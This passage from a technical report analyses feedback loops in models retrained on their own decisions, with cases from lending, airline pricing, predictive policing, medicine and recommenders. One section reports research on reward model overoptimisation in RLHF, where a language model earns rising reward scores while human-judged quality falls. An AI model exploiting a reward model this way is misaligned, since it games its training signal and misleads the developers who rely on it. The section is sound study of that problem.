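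Proposition 2 relies on the non-exploring assumption, so it applies to cautious learners, which never extrapolate too generously. The straight line in the two-action example violates this assumption. When refit on the best policy's log, it assigns action 1 to everyone the old policy had refused. A misspecified model can stop a self-confirming refusal by extrapolating too generously, because the lender then learns from the defaults.

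The same paper includes a simulation based on American credit scores, with a population that is 80% white and 20% black and a lender that breaks even at 70% repayment. For a range of initial cut-offs between 500 and 800, the researchers drew 10,000 scores, kept the repayment data for people above the cut-off, and fitted a logistic regression, which models the probability of repayment as an S-shaped function of the score. They then tested the resulting policy on a million simulated applicants. Initial cut-offs of 650 or more produced essentially useless policies, while some lower cut-offs produced nearly optimal ones.

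The sample was too large for a shortage of data to be the cause. The policies learned after high cut-offs also accepted black and white applicants at equal rates, as any policy that accepts everyone or refuses everyone would. Most likely they accepted nearly everyone, because a curve fitted only to high scorers, who almost always repay, is nearly flat. That would make the simulation more an example of bad extrapolation, like the second fit in the two-action example, than of the lock-in that Proposition 2 describes. The simulation also covers only one refit, and a lender that then accepted everyone would soon observe the defaults missing from its data.

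The example by Valdrighi and colleagues from the first section has no such escape, and the lender ends up refusing nine good applicants in ten. In their proof, the feature x is −1 for the common type of applicant and 1 for the rare type. The model has one parameter θ between 0 and some maximum B, gives each applicant the score θx, and predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts applicants who score zero or more.

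With outcomes for all applicants, the average logistic loss is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

Its derivative is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) − 0.1, which is at least 0.4 for any allowed θ, so the loss increases with θ and the best fit is θ = 0. But a lender that starts with any positive θ accepts only the rare type. The loss on those applicants is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which decreases as θ increases, so the best fit is θ = B, at the opposite end of the allowed range however large B is.

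In the standard theory of performative prediction, retraining on complete outcomes converges if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model. Here their behaviour doesn't respond at all, so retraining on complete outcomes would reach the right answer in one step. Retraining only on accepted applicants has two fixed points, θ = 0 and θ = B. At θ = 0, everyone has a score of zero and gets a loan, so the lender sees all the outcomes and θ stays at 0. If θ is even slightly positive, the next refit moves it to B, where it stays.

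This example is extreme because the model has no intercept. It is meant to show that the gap has no general limit smaller than the full parameter range. Practical credit models are more flexible, but any feature that helped one group and hurt another could produce a milder version of the same problem.

### Steady decline in airline pricing

Airlines face a similar loop when they divide a flight's seats between a low fare and a high fare. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, describe what happens when an airline uses past high-fare sales to set the protection level, the number of seats it holds back for the high fare, without accounting for high-fare customers who would have bought a low-fare ticket if they could. When more low-fare seats are available, the airline sells fewer high-fare tickets. It takes that as weak demand,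 protects fewer seats on the next flight, and sells fewer high-fare tickets again.

A conference paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), works through an example with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. The airline uses Littlewood's rule, a standard industry formula, which protects one more seat for the high fare as long as the chance of selling it at that fare exceeds 0.7. The protection level is therefore the 30% quantile of high-fare demand, the number that demand stays at or below on 30% of flights.

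The revenue manager believes about 75 low-fare customers arrive first, followed by about 75 high-fare customers. With random arrivals around that average, the 30% quantile of high-fare demand is 70. In reality, three groups of about 50 arrive one after another. The first group buys only low-fare tickets. The second buys a low-fare ticket if one is available and pays the high fare otherwise. The third buys only high-fare tickets. The best protection level is 95.

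With a protection level of 70, the airline sells 30 cheap seats and nearly always fills the other 70 at the high fare. Its revenue is about 91, compared with between 96 and 97 at the best level. The loss becomes serious when the manager updates the level from sales. The researchers used a stochastic approximation algorithm, which adjusts the level a little after every flight. In the usual version, the level rises by 0.3 of a step if high-fare sales exceeded it and falls by 0.7 of a step if they didn't. The rises and falls balance when sales are at or below the level on 30% of flights, as Littlewood's rule requires.

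But high-fare sales almost never exceed the protection level. When 70 seats are protected, the airline sells its 30 cheap seats early, and about 100 customers willing to pay the high fare compete for the remaining 70. High-fare sales are exactly 70, so the level falls. At 60 protected seats, sales are exactly 60, and the level falls again. In ten simulated sequences of flights that started with all 100 seats protected, the level fell to zero, the worst possible value. The airline then sells almost every seat at 0.7 and earns about 70. It would have earned much more by keeping its original model, even though that model was wrong.

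In this example the airline could prevent the decline by counting everyone who asked for a high-fare ticket, including those it turned away. At a protection level of 70, it would count about 100 people per flight. The 30% quantile of that demand is 95, which is the best protection level.

Kleywegt and colleagues state that protection levels can also spiral down when the counts are complete. Suppose the flexible customers arrive first. If the airline protects 80 seats, 20 flexible customers buy cheap tickets, and about 80 high-fare customers remain to be counted. The 30% quantile of that count is about 75, so the airline protects 75 seats. The next count is then about 75, and its 30% quantile is about 70. Each full re-estimate lowers the level by around five seats, until only the 50 or so customers who insist on the high fare are left to count. The manager has complete records of the quantity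 being estimated, but the manager's model does not account for customers whose choice depends on the airline's own policy.

### Equilibrium with a wrong model

Economists have a general theory of where such processes can end. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study people who learn from the results of their own actions through a model that may be wrong. For a single decision-maker, a policy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

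- The policy is optimal under that belief.
- The belief gives weight only to those models in the family that best fit the data which the policy itself generates.

They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and weight it by how often the policy takes each action. If the noise is normal with a known variance, this reduces to the policy-weighted squared error L_π from the previous section, up to a constant factor. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is then the same as a policy that reproduces itself under retraining.

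The two-action example has two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the threshold is at 0.419, and the analyst has the relevant data but the line cannot fit it. In the second, the analyst takes action 2 everywhere. There are then no records of action 1, so every line fits equally well, including one that predicts 0 in all contexts and justifies never trying action 1. The lender that refuses everyone is in this second kind of equilibrium.

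Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists under mild conditions. They also prove that if a learner's behaviour settles, it settles at an equilibrium, though for technical reasons this second theorem adds small random disturbances to the payoffs. Neither theorem implies that behaviour will settle. To guarantee that a learner reaches a particular equilibrium, they have to choose its initial beliefs and allow it to make mistakes that shrink over time.

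An equilibrium under a wrong model can still lead to the best decision. In one example, a worker decides how hard to work under a tax whose rate rises with income. If the worker believes the tax is a single percentage of income, they mistake the average rate for the higher rate on the last unit earned, and they work more than is best for them. If the worker instead fits a straight line with an intercept, then under the example's assumptions the slope equals the average extra tax per extra unit earned around the worker's usual income. The worker then chooses exactly the right effort, even though the line is wrong about other incomes, because the decision doesn't depend on them.

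Another of their examples has no settled policy. A firm can charge a price of 2, at which it sells 34 units on average, or a price of 10, at which it sells 2. The low price is better because it brings in revenue of 68, compared with 20 at the high price. The firm believes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that matches the true average sales has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside the firm's ranges.

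If the firm charges the low price of 2, its best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which matches sales at that price exactly. This fit predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the firm raises its price. It then sells only 2 units. Every line in its family that matches those sales predicts revenue of at least 53 at the low price, so the firm cuts its price again. A firm that refits only on its latest results would alternate between the two prices forever, earning an average of 44 per period.

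The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the firm charges a price of 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and 10 in the other. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, which predicts revenue of 66.7 at both prices, so the firm has no reason to prefer either. A firm that pools all its data approaches this mixture. When it has charged the high price in more than one period out of 36, its fit predicts more revenue at the low price, and when it has done so less often, at the high price. The firm never stops switching prices, but the loss becomes small.

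This example comes from Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991). According to Esponda and Pouzo, Nyarko studied a special case of the same pricing problem and showed that no single price can be a steady state. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) cite Nyarko as evidence that beliefs can fail to converge under economically natural conditions. They prove that beliefs and actions do converge in certain models where the possible actions form a continuous range and one number summarises the learner's beliefs. The firm in the example has only two prices, so it can't settle on one in between.

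These results in economics mostly concern Bayesian learners, who keep all their past data. A lender that retrains only on its latest quarter's data lacks that source of stability, so it can cycle, as in the two-action example, even where a lender with the same model and the full history would settle.

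## Evidence from policing, credit, medicine, recommendation and language models

The examples so far show what can happen when a model retrains on the results of its own decisions. Measuring the effect in practice would ideally take a deployed system, several rounds of retraining, and outcomes for the cases the system would normally turn away. No study in this section has all three. Some use real decision records but train each model only once. Others repeat the retraining in a simulation, where the researchers decide how the world responds.

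| Field | Real | Simulated | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Past crime records and drug-use estimates for Oakland | Patrols and the crimes they find | Daily, for a year or more |
| Credit, real loans | Applications, repayments and a set of loans granted at random | Nothing | None |
| Credit, artificial loans | Nothing | Applicants, decisions and repayments | 500 rounds |
| Medicine | Patient records and doctors' decisions | Nothing in the main results | None |
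| Recommendation | Nothing | Users, items and ratings | Every round |
| Language models | Prompts, responses and the trained models | Human judgements of the responses | Four rounds |

### Policing

Some police forces use software to decide where to send patrols. The best-known program, PredPol, raises a district's predicted crime rate after each recorded incident and lets the increase fade with time, as in a model of earthquake aftershocks. Its only data are records of incidents that residents report or officers discover, and officers can only discover crime where they patrol.

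Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this process as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers districts A and B, and the share of A balls in the urn is the probability that the officer visits A that day. Each time the officer finds a crime, a ball of that district's colour goes into the urn. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B has only about 52% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of B balls still approaches 100%, so the officer ends up going only to B. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of A balls settles at a random value, and the starting balls determine how likely each value is. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

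The error comes from counting crimes without dividing by visits. An officer who spends 90 days in B and 10 days in A finds about 9.9 crimes in B and 1 in A. Dividing by the days spent in each district would recover the rates of 11% and 10%. The urn model doesn't account for how often each district is patrolled, much as the airline's model left out the effect of its own seat limits.

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model on Oakland figures that Lum and Isaac had compiled for a 2016 simulation of PredPol. They compared the district with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen district that had 7. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 incidents a day in the first district and 2.36 in the second, which would justify sending 61% of patrols to the first. When only discovered incidents were counted, the urn model converged on sending every patrol to the first district over 1,000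 simulated runs of 1,000 days each. In 300 simulated years of the PredPol algorithm, retrained daily on the latest 180 days of data, allocations varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports cannot remove it entirely, but the remaining error can be small in their urn model. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, solving their equation for the example with rates of 10% and 11% gives B about 54% of patrols, close to the correct 52%. For the two Oakland districts, the share is about 66% instead of 61%. The simulated PredPol seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports. All these results assume that residents report crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies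 by area and type of crime.

Whether the runaway urn leads to bad decisions depends on the aim. Ensign and colleagues want patrols allocated in proportion to crime. A department that wanted its only officer to find as many crimes as possible would be right to send the officer to B every day, although its estimate of crime in A would be badly wrong.

In these simulations, crime does not respond to patrols and no hidden information affects where the officer goes, so neither changed behaviour nor confounding contributes to the error. Discarding enough discovered incidents to offset the extra patrols makes the urn settle at the correct shares, so the whole error comes from selective discovery combined with a model that does not account for it. The starting records and crime rates come from Oakland, but the feedback loop is simulated.

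### Credit

Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, granted loans to 1,967 applicants at random, which lenders rarely do. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) compared these loans with 39,579 that the company had approved by score, as usual. Of the loans approved by score, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the random loans. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

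Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random loans represent everyone who applied, these figures imply that between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted. Most refusals were therefore correct, but roughly a fifth of the people refused would have repaid, and Monedo could not identify them from its ordinary records.

The researchers trained models on the approved loans and tested them on the random loans. They measured accuracy partly by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When they estimated the AUC from approved loans alone, the typical error was 0.12. They also estimated the default rate the lender would see if it accepted the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, with a typical error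 of 3.6 percentage points on a true rate of about 24%.

The damage to training was harder to detect. A model trained without the refused applicants had an AUC of 0.798 on the random loans. The best of nine corrections, which guesses outcomes for a selected few of the refused applicants, raised this to 0.817 and lowered the default rate from 23.9% to 22.1%. Only four of the nine ranked above making no correction. The worst, which treats every refused applicant as a defaulter, raised the default rate to 31.4%. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training would raise the return on each dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points, and that better evaluation, which helps the lender choose how many applicants to accept, would raise it by up to 5.67 points.

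These comparisons involve a single round of training. To study the loop, the same researchers simulated applicants, 70% of whom would default, and had a lender accept the best 15% in each of 500 rounds. The lender retrained on its growing set of accepted loans using boosted trees, a flexible method that sums many small decision trees. A comparison model learned from the outcomes of all applicants, including those the lender refused.

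The lender's model improved gradually as records accumulated, but it never caught up with the model trained on everyone. Its default rate was six percentage points higher on average. The lender's own records did not reveal the problem, because the default rate was about 1.4% when measured on accepted loans but about 21% on a representative sample of new applicants.

This result differs from the pooled version of the two-action example, where each refit made the policy slightly worse. The difference is probably due to the model family, because boosted trees, unlike a straight line, can use new records in one region without changing their predictions in another. Their predictions are still guesses where there are no records. For one feature, the lender had no accepted loans in a range that included the most common values among applicants.

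In this basic simulation, the lender decides only on recorded features and applicants do not react, so the loss comes from missing outcomes and from the way trees extrapolate. The researchers then added confounding by hiding a feature from the model and letting that feature override some of the lender's decisions. The loss exceeded five percentage points both with no overrides and when overrides replaced all of the model's decisions, so a loss of this size did not require confounding.

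The split is less clear for Monedo's real loans. The company automated its approvals, so loan officers' private impressions probably had little influence, although older models may have used features that newer ones lacked. Reweighting the approved loans to resemble the full set of applicants lowered the default rate only from 23.9% to 23.5%. If a rigid model had been fitting approved applicants at the expense of others, reweighting should have helped more. This suggests that missing outcomes did more harm than misspecification, but the evidence is weak because reweighting cannot supply records for kinds of applicants that Monedo always refused.

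### Medicine

Doctors test the patients they are worried about, so a model trained on test results has data only on those patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examines this problem in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained three large ECG models to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The training data came from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure for examining the heart's arteries.

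Across 2,437 hospital visits by catheterised patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits in which patients had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They could not know which of these patients had blocked arteries, so they checked for major cardiac events in the following 30 days. For this outcome, the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478. All three models ranked patients worse than chance and tended to give higher scores to those who were less likely to have an event.

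A hypothetical example shows how this reversal can arise. Suppose one patient in ten has a form of heart disease that an ECG cannot detect. Doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test 90% of those with the disease, because of their symptoms, and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, they therefore test 90 with the disease and 90 without it. Half of these tested patients have the disease, compared with a tenth of those with abnormal ECGs. A model trained on tested patients learns to associate a normal ECG with a higher risk of this disease. That association is correct for the tested patients, but only 10 of the 820 untested patients with normal ECGs have the disease.

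The comparison between hospital groups changes both the patients and the outcome, since needing a stent is not the same as having a cardiac event. To help separate the two, the researchers trained models for particular diagnoses on patients in Chongqing who had all had their arteries imaged, then applied them to the same untested emergency patients. Models for three kinds of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG had AUCs from 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. In the tenth of patients with the lowest angina scores, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% in the tenth with the highest. All these models were tested on the same patients and the same outcome, so the choice of diagnosis must matter.

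The researchers also simulated the mechanism with exact probabilities instead of fitted models, which removed misspecification and sampling error. The AUC in untested patients still fell to 0.38, below the 0.5 expected by chance, when the ECG could not detect 70% of cases and doctors relied heavily on other signs. This reversal occurred only when selective testing and undetectable disease were both present. Reweighting by the ECG alone did not prevent it, but reweighting by everything that influenced the doctors did. Confounding by information outside the record therefore caused the reversal in the simulation. The hospital results fit this explanation, although they cannot rule out a contribution from the models' own limits.

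Doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who is comatose after a cardiac arrest because they expect the patient not to recover. The patient dies as a result, and nobody learns whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. A model trained to count such deaths as failures to recover will largely predict when doctors stop treatment. If doctors then act on its predictions, the resulting deaths will appear to confirm those predictions.

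*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), a treatment decision or another fatal event such as organ failure had hidden the outcome of interest. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The researchers used these estimates alongside the known outcomes of the other patients.

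Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could differ substantially in the probabilities they gave to patients with unknown outcomes. Bringing a model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. One explanation is misspecification, if the model is too rigid to fit both groups. But a flexible model would face the same conflict if patients with identical records had different prospects in the two groups, perhaps because doctors noticed something they didn't record. The experts could also be wrong. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as imperfect guides, so the study can show that models disagree about the patients with unknown outcomes, but not how large any model's error is.

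The cause of error here also depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts survival under ordinary care, withdrawing treatment changes the outcome, which is a performative effect. If it predicts recovery under continued treatment, which is what doctors and families need to know, the outcome is missing for patients whose treatment was withdrawn. Neither medical study retrains a model on decisions that an earlier model influenced, so both document the conditions for a feedback loop but not a loop itself.

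### Recommendation

A streaming service retrains its recommender on ratings of films that earlier versions recommended. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes how this can narrow what people see. One user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to show both of them drama first, their high ratings lead it to recommend more drama, and it learns nothing about their other tastes. The loss is hard to notice because both users like what they are shown.

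Recommender systems usually pool the ratings from every round and fit one model to them. Krauth and colleagues argue that this gives biased estimates because it treats the rounds as independent, even though earlier ratings determined later recommendations. If the model family is correct, pooling does no lasting harm as long as the system keeps showing every item to every kind of user. A recommender that mostly shows the items with the highest predicted ratings doesn't meet this condition.

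Even a perfectly specified model can go wrong solely because outcomes are missing. Suppose a system compares films by their average ratings, and a film that 60% of viewers would like competes with one known to please 50%. After five viewers have tried the better film, there is a 32% chance that at most two of them liked it. In that case, the system drops it in favour of the other film and never collects the ratings that would correct the mistake.

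Practical recommenders also use misspecified models. Matrix factorisation, a common method, describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, then predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. A short list cannot represent every combination of tastes, so the fit depends on which items the system showed.

Krauth and colleagues tested a correction for the feedback loop in several simulated environments. It improved predictions more than earlier corrections did, and it made recommendations less alike where the loop had made them more alike. They also cite earlier simulations in which ignoring feedback made recommenders perform worse. These results support the claim that the loop is harmful in simulations, but the size of the harm depends on how researchers model users' behaviour. Changed behaviour is a separate problem, because better estimates would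 not by themselves bring back users who have left, like those in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues.

A platform could test these predictions by showing users a small share of items at random and comparing their ratings with its model's forecasts. This check requires real users, not simulated ones. Monedo's random loans made a similar comparison possible for credit.

### Language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In this report's terms, the prompt is the context, the response is the action, the language model is the policy and the reward model is the outcome model.

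As training proceeds, the language model produces responses unlike those in the original comparisons. The reward model's scores keep rising, but people's opinion of the responses stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes it to misspecification, where the reward model that best fits the original language model's responses is not the one that best fits the trained model's.

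They tested the explanation by refitting the reward model during training without any new comparisons, giving more weight to the original responses that the current language model had become more likely to produce. This led to better final models than standard training on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. Because the data contained no new information, the gain must come from fitting the old data differently, as expected if the reward model is misspecified. The experiment does not show how much overoptimisation remains for other reasons, such as having few comparisons of the relevant kind.

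Developers can also collect comparisons of the policy's new responses and refit the reward model on them. The policy then influences its own training data, as the lender's retrained model does. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors can build up this way and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied responses.

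The most direct experiment found mostly the opposite. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter language model, collecting comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and much smaller reward models, mainly with 70 million parameters, were trained to predict its preferences. The researchers could then compare the policy's score from the smaller models with its score from the larger one.

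Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance if each round restarted from the original language model. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every method.

One reason for the improvement is that overrating corrects itself, as it does in lending. The policy produces more of the responses that the reward model overrates, and the judge marks them down. The judge also compares every pair the policy produces, so there are no selective labels. Good responses that the reward model underrates could still stay out of the data if the policy rarely produces them.

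Training on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than training on the latest round alone, much as pooling helped in the two-action example. But by the fourth round, the pooled data were also four times as large. When Wolf and colleagues limited the pooled sample to the size of a single round, training on it worked only slightly better than training on the latest round. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore came from having more data rather than from mixing data from different policies.

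The loop did cause problems when each round continued from the previous round's policy. With data sampled from all rounds, those policies could not recover from early overoptimisation, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their responses had become less varied, much as the 2023 warning describes. Restarting from the original language model each round avoided this problem but limited how far the policy could improve.

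The errors that remained must have come from misspecification, limited data or both. The simulated judge never changed and saw the same prompts and responses as the reward model, which rules out changed preferences and confounding. Reward models with 160 million parameters did consistently better than those with 70 million. This suggests that the smaller model family was misspecified, but a larger pretrained model may also learn more from the same data, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. Human judges would also be less consistent than the simulated one.

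Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, propose learning reward models from the feedback users generate in ordinary use, which is cheaper than paying people to compare responses. These labels are again selective, because most users rate only the responses they feel strongly about. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that clicks and copies provide no definite negative examples, since a user who does not copy a response may have disliked it or may have had no use for a copy. Some responses are also more likely than others to draw a reaction.

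Users can introduce confounding, a problem that *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* raises for preference data in general. For example, specialists may ask harder questions and also judge the answers more strictly. A reward model without information about who is asking could then score answers to hard questions too low, because stricter judges rated them.

Users also make mistakes, and wrong labels can cause damage that looks like the damage from missing ones. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a small set of reliable labels to estimate how often the other labels were wrong for each kind of response. They corrected for these errors when training reward models, then used those models to train language models. On HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, the correction raised one language model's safety score from 0.665 to 0.794 and another's from 0.522 to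 0.696. These gains involved no selection or feedback loop, so a company that retrained on its users' clicks could see losses of this size from labelling errors alone. It would need reliable labels for a random sample of responses to distinguish these losses from those caused by feedback bias.

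## Why random exploration covers actions without balancing them

A lender that grants some loans at random will eventually have repayment records for every kind of applicant. But most of its records will still come from the applicants its model already favoured, so a misspecified model will mainly fit those applicants.

### Coverage and balance

A policy has coverage if π(a|x) is above zero for every action in every context. It has balance if its log records each action over the same distribution of contexts. The contexts in which a policy takes action a have the distribution

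p(x|a) = π(a|x) p(x) / π̄(a),

where p(x) is the distribution of contexts in the population and π̄(a) is the overall share of cases in which the policy takes action a. These distributions are the same for every action only if π(a|x) = π̄(a) in all contexts, so a balanced policy ignores the context.

Actions can be balanced even if some have far fewer records than others. A lender that grants 1% of applications by lottery makes few loans, but its borrowers are a fair sample of everyone who applied. Balance also implies coverage for any action the policy ever takes, because an action with the same probability in every case must have a probability above zero in all of them if it has one in any.

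Coverage does not imply balance. Under ε-greedy with K actions, the favoured action has probability 1 − ε + ε/K and any other has ε/K, so a given action is

1 + K(1 − ε)/ε

times as likely in a context where the model favours it as in a context where the model doesn't. At ε = 0.1 this ratio is 19 with two actions and 91 with ten. Unless the model favours the same action everywhere, the log is balanced only at ε = 1, when every decision is random.

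*Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits* (Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) points out that the way a bandit algorithm explores now affects the bias and variance of the models it fits later. *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits* (2018) adds that uneven assignment of contexts to actions is likely to bias the outcome model while samples are small, and that misspecification makes this bias worse.

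### What coverage secures

Kilbertus and colleagues call a lending policy "exploring" if every group that could apply has some chance of a loan. A fixed rule, such as granting every hundredth application, would also qualify, so the policy doesn't strictly have to be random.

Their Proposition 4 states that data from any exploring policy can, in principle, identify the best policy. The proof divides the profit or loss on each loan by the probability that the old policy granted it. The average over the old policy's log, weighted this way, equals the true profit of whichever new policy the lender wants to assess. The best policy usually refuses some people outright, which an exploring policy never does, so the proof approaches it through a sequence of exploring policies. The nth policy lends to everyone the best policy would accept and to a share 1/n of the rest. As n grows, the profit or loss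 from lending to the rest shrinks towards zero, and the estimated profit approaches that of the best policy.

The proposition concerns averages over unlimited data and depends on the weights, so it gives no guarantee for a lender that fits an outcome model to the same log without weighting.

In the two-action example, an analyst who takes action 2 everywhere can find the best policy by exploring, even without weights. Any amount of ε-greedy exploration makes the analyst take action 1 with the same small probability in every context. The records of action 1 are therefore balanced across contexts, so with enough of them least squares returns the coin-flip line, −0.25 + 1.5x, and the next greedy policy is the best one. The records stop being balanced once the policy has become good and chooses different actions in different contexts.

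Deciding every case at random would keep the log balanced, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider this unacceptable or unethical in practice, since a court would have to release defendants by coin flip. They suggest that a lender might prefer to grant every loan predicted to be profitable and randomize only its decisions on the other applicants. This policy explores, but most of its records come from applicants with high model scores.

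### Refitting the two-action example

Suppose the analyst has found the best policy, which takes action 1 when x is above 0.5 and action 2 when it is below. The analyst now adds ε-greedy exploration, collects a long log and refits the straight lines without weights. The policy with exploration takes the disfavoured action with probability q = ε/2, so action 1 appears in a share q of the logged cases below 0.5 and a share 1 − q of those above. Because x falls in each half of its range equally often, q is also the share of action 1's records that come from the lower half.

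The usual regression formulas give the new line for action 1:

- The mean of x over its records is 0.25q + 0.75(1 − q) = 0.75 − q/2, and the mean payoff is 1 − q.
- The covariance of x and the payoff is q(1 − q)/2.
- The variance of x is (1 + 12q(1 − q))/48.
- The slope is therefore b = 24q(1 − q) / (1 + 12q(1 − q)).

A least-squares line passes through the two means, so it reaches 0.5, the value of action 2, at

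x = 0.75 − q/2 − (0.5 − q)/b.

This is the threshold of the next greedy policy. If it is zero or less, the policy again chooses action 1 in every case. For a threshold s between 0 and 0.5, the policy earns 0.5 + s/2 per case.

| ε | Share of action 1's records from below 0.5 | Slope of the new line | Next threshold | Reward per case of the next greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.21 | action 1 everywhere | 0.500 |
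| 0.1 | 5% | 0.73 | 0.105 | 0.553 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.04 | 0.315 | 0.657 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 1.32 | 0.422 | 0.711 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 1.48 | 0.483 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

For any ε below about 0.08, the next policy takes action 1 everywhere, just as it does after a purely greedy log. At ε = 0.1, which would be a lot of random decisions for a lender, the next policy recovers only about a fifth of the reward lost after a purely greedy log. The threshold returns to 0.5 only when every decision is random.

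The log contains the evidence the analyst needs. Out of 10,000 cases at ε = 0.1, about 250 are trials of action 1 with x below 0.5, and their average payoff is close to zero. But another 4,750 trials of action 1 have x above 0.5, where the payoff averages 1, and these mostly determine the fitted line. At x = 0.25, the line predicts a payoff of about 0.61. More cases would not help, because the share of records from each half would stay the same.

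The same imbalance would do little harm if the model family were correct. If the analyst fitted one payoff level to each half of the range, the estimates would approach 0 and 1 for any ε above zero. Even at ε = 0.02, 10,000 cases would include about 50 trials of action 1 in the lower half. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 1 in this example, so the estimate from those 50 trials would have a standard error of about 0.14, small enough to show that action 1 is worth less than 0.5 in the lower half.

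Guo and Xu (2026) show in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* that when the model is misspecified, the unweighted estimate generally converges to the wrong value, even if every action keeps a positive probability of being chosen. For the same reason, Chen, Lu and Song (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making*, use ordinary least squares with ε-greedy when the linear model is correct and inverse propensity weighting when it is not.

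### Exploring in every round

The table covers a single refit. If the analyst keeps ε at 0.1 and refits on the latest batch each time, the successive thresholds are 0.105, 0.516, 0.148 and 0.521, and the policy continues to alternate between poor and good. A poor policy takes action 1 almost everywhere, which makes the log nearly balanced and the next fit good. The good policy then unbalances the log again, so the fit after it is poor.

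Pooling all past batches stops the alternation, as it did without exploration. The threshold settles where retraining returns the same policy. This was 0.419 for a purely greedy analyst, and it rises to 0.429 at ε = 0.1, 0.438 at ε = 0.2 and 0.455 at ε = 0.4. The greedy policies at these three higher thresholds get rewards of 0.714, 0.719 and 0.728, compared with 0.709 without exploration. These figures exclude the reward lost to random decisions. Pooling does much more than exploration to prevent bad policies here, and exploration only slightly reduces the remaining error.

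Part of the instability comes from the greedy rule's abrupt switch between actions. At ε = 0.1, the probability of action 1 jumps from 5% to 95% at the threshold, so a small shift in the fitted line sharply changes which records the analyst collects near the threshold. Guo and Xu find that policies with smooth probabilities stabilize more reliably. One example is Boltzmann sampling, which gives each action a probability that rises gradually with its predicted reward. The log from a smooth policy is still unbalanced, because the probabilities still depend on the context.

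How much exploration an analyst needs also depends on how wrong the model is. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show this for FALCON+, which explores less as its parameter γ grows. While 1/γ is larger than the average misspecification error, regret falls as fast as it would under a correct model. Once 1/γ drops below that error, which is 0.25 in the two-action example, regret may rise again. Most algorithms explore less as their data accumulate, so they will eventually cross this threshold unless their models are exactly right.

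### Simulations with random acceptances

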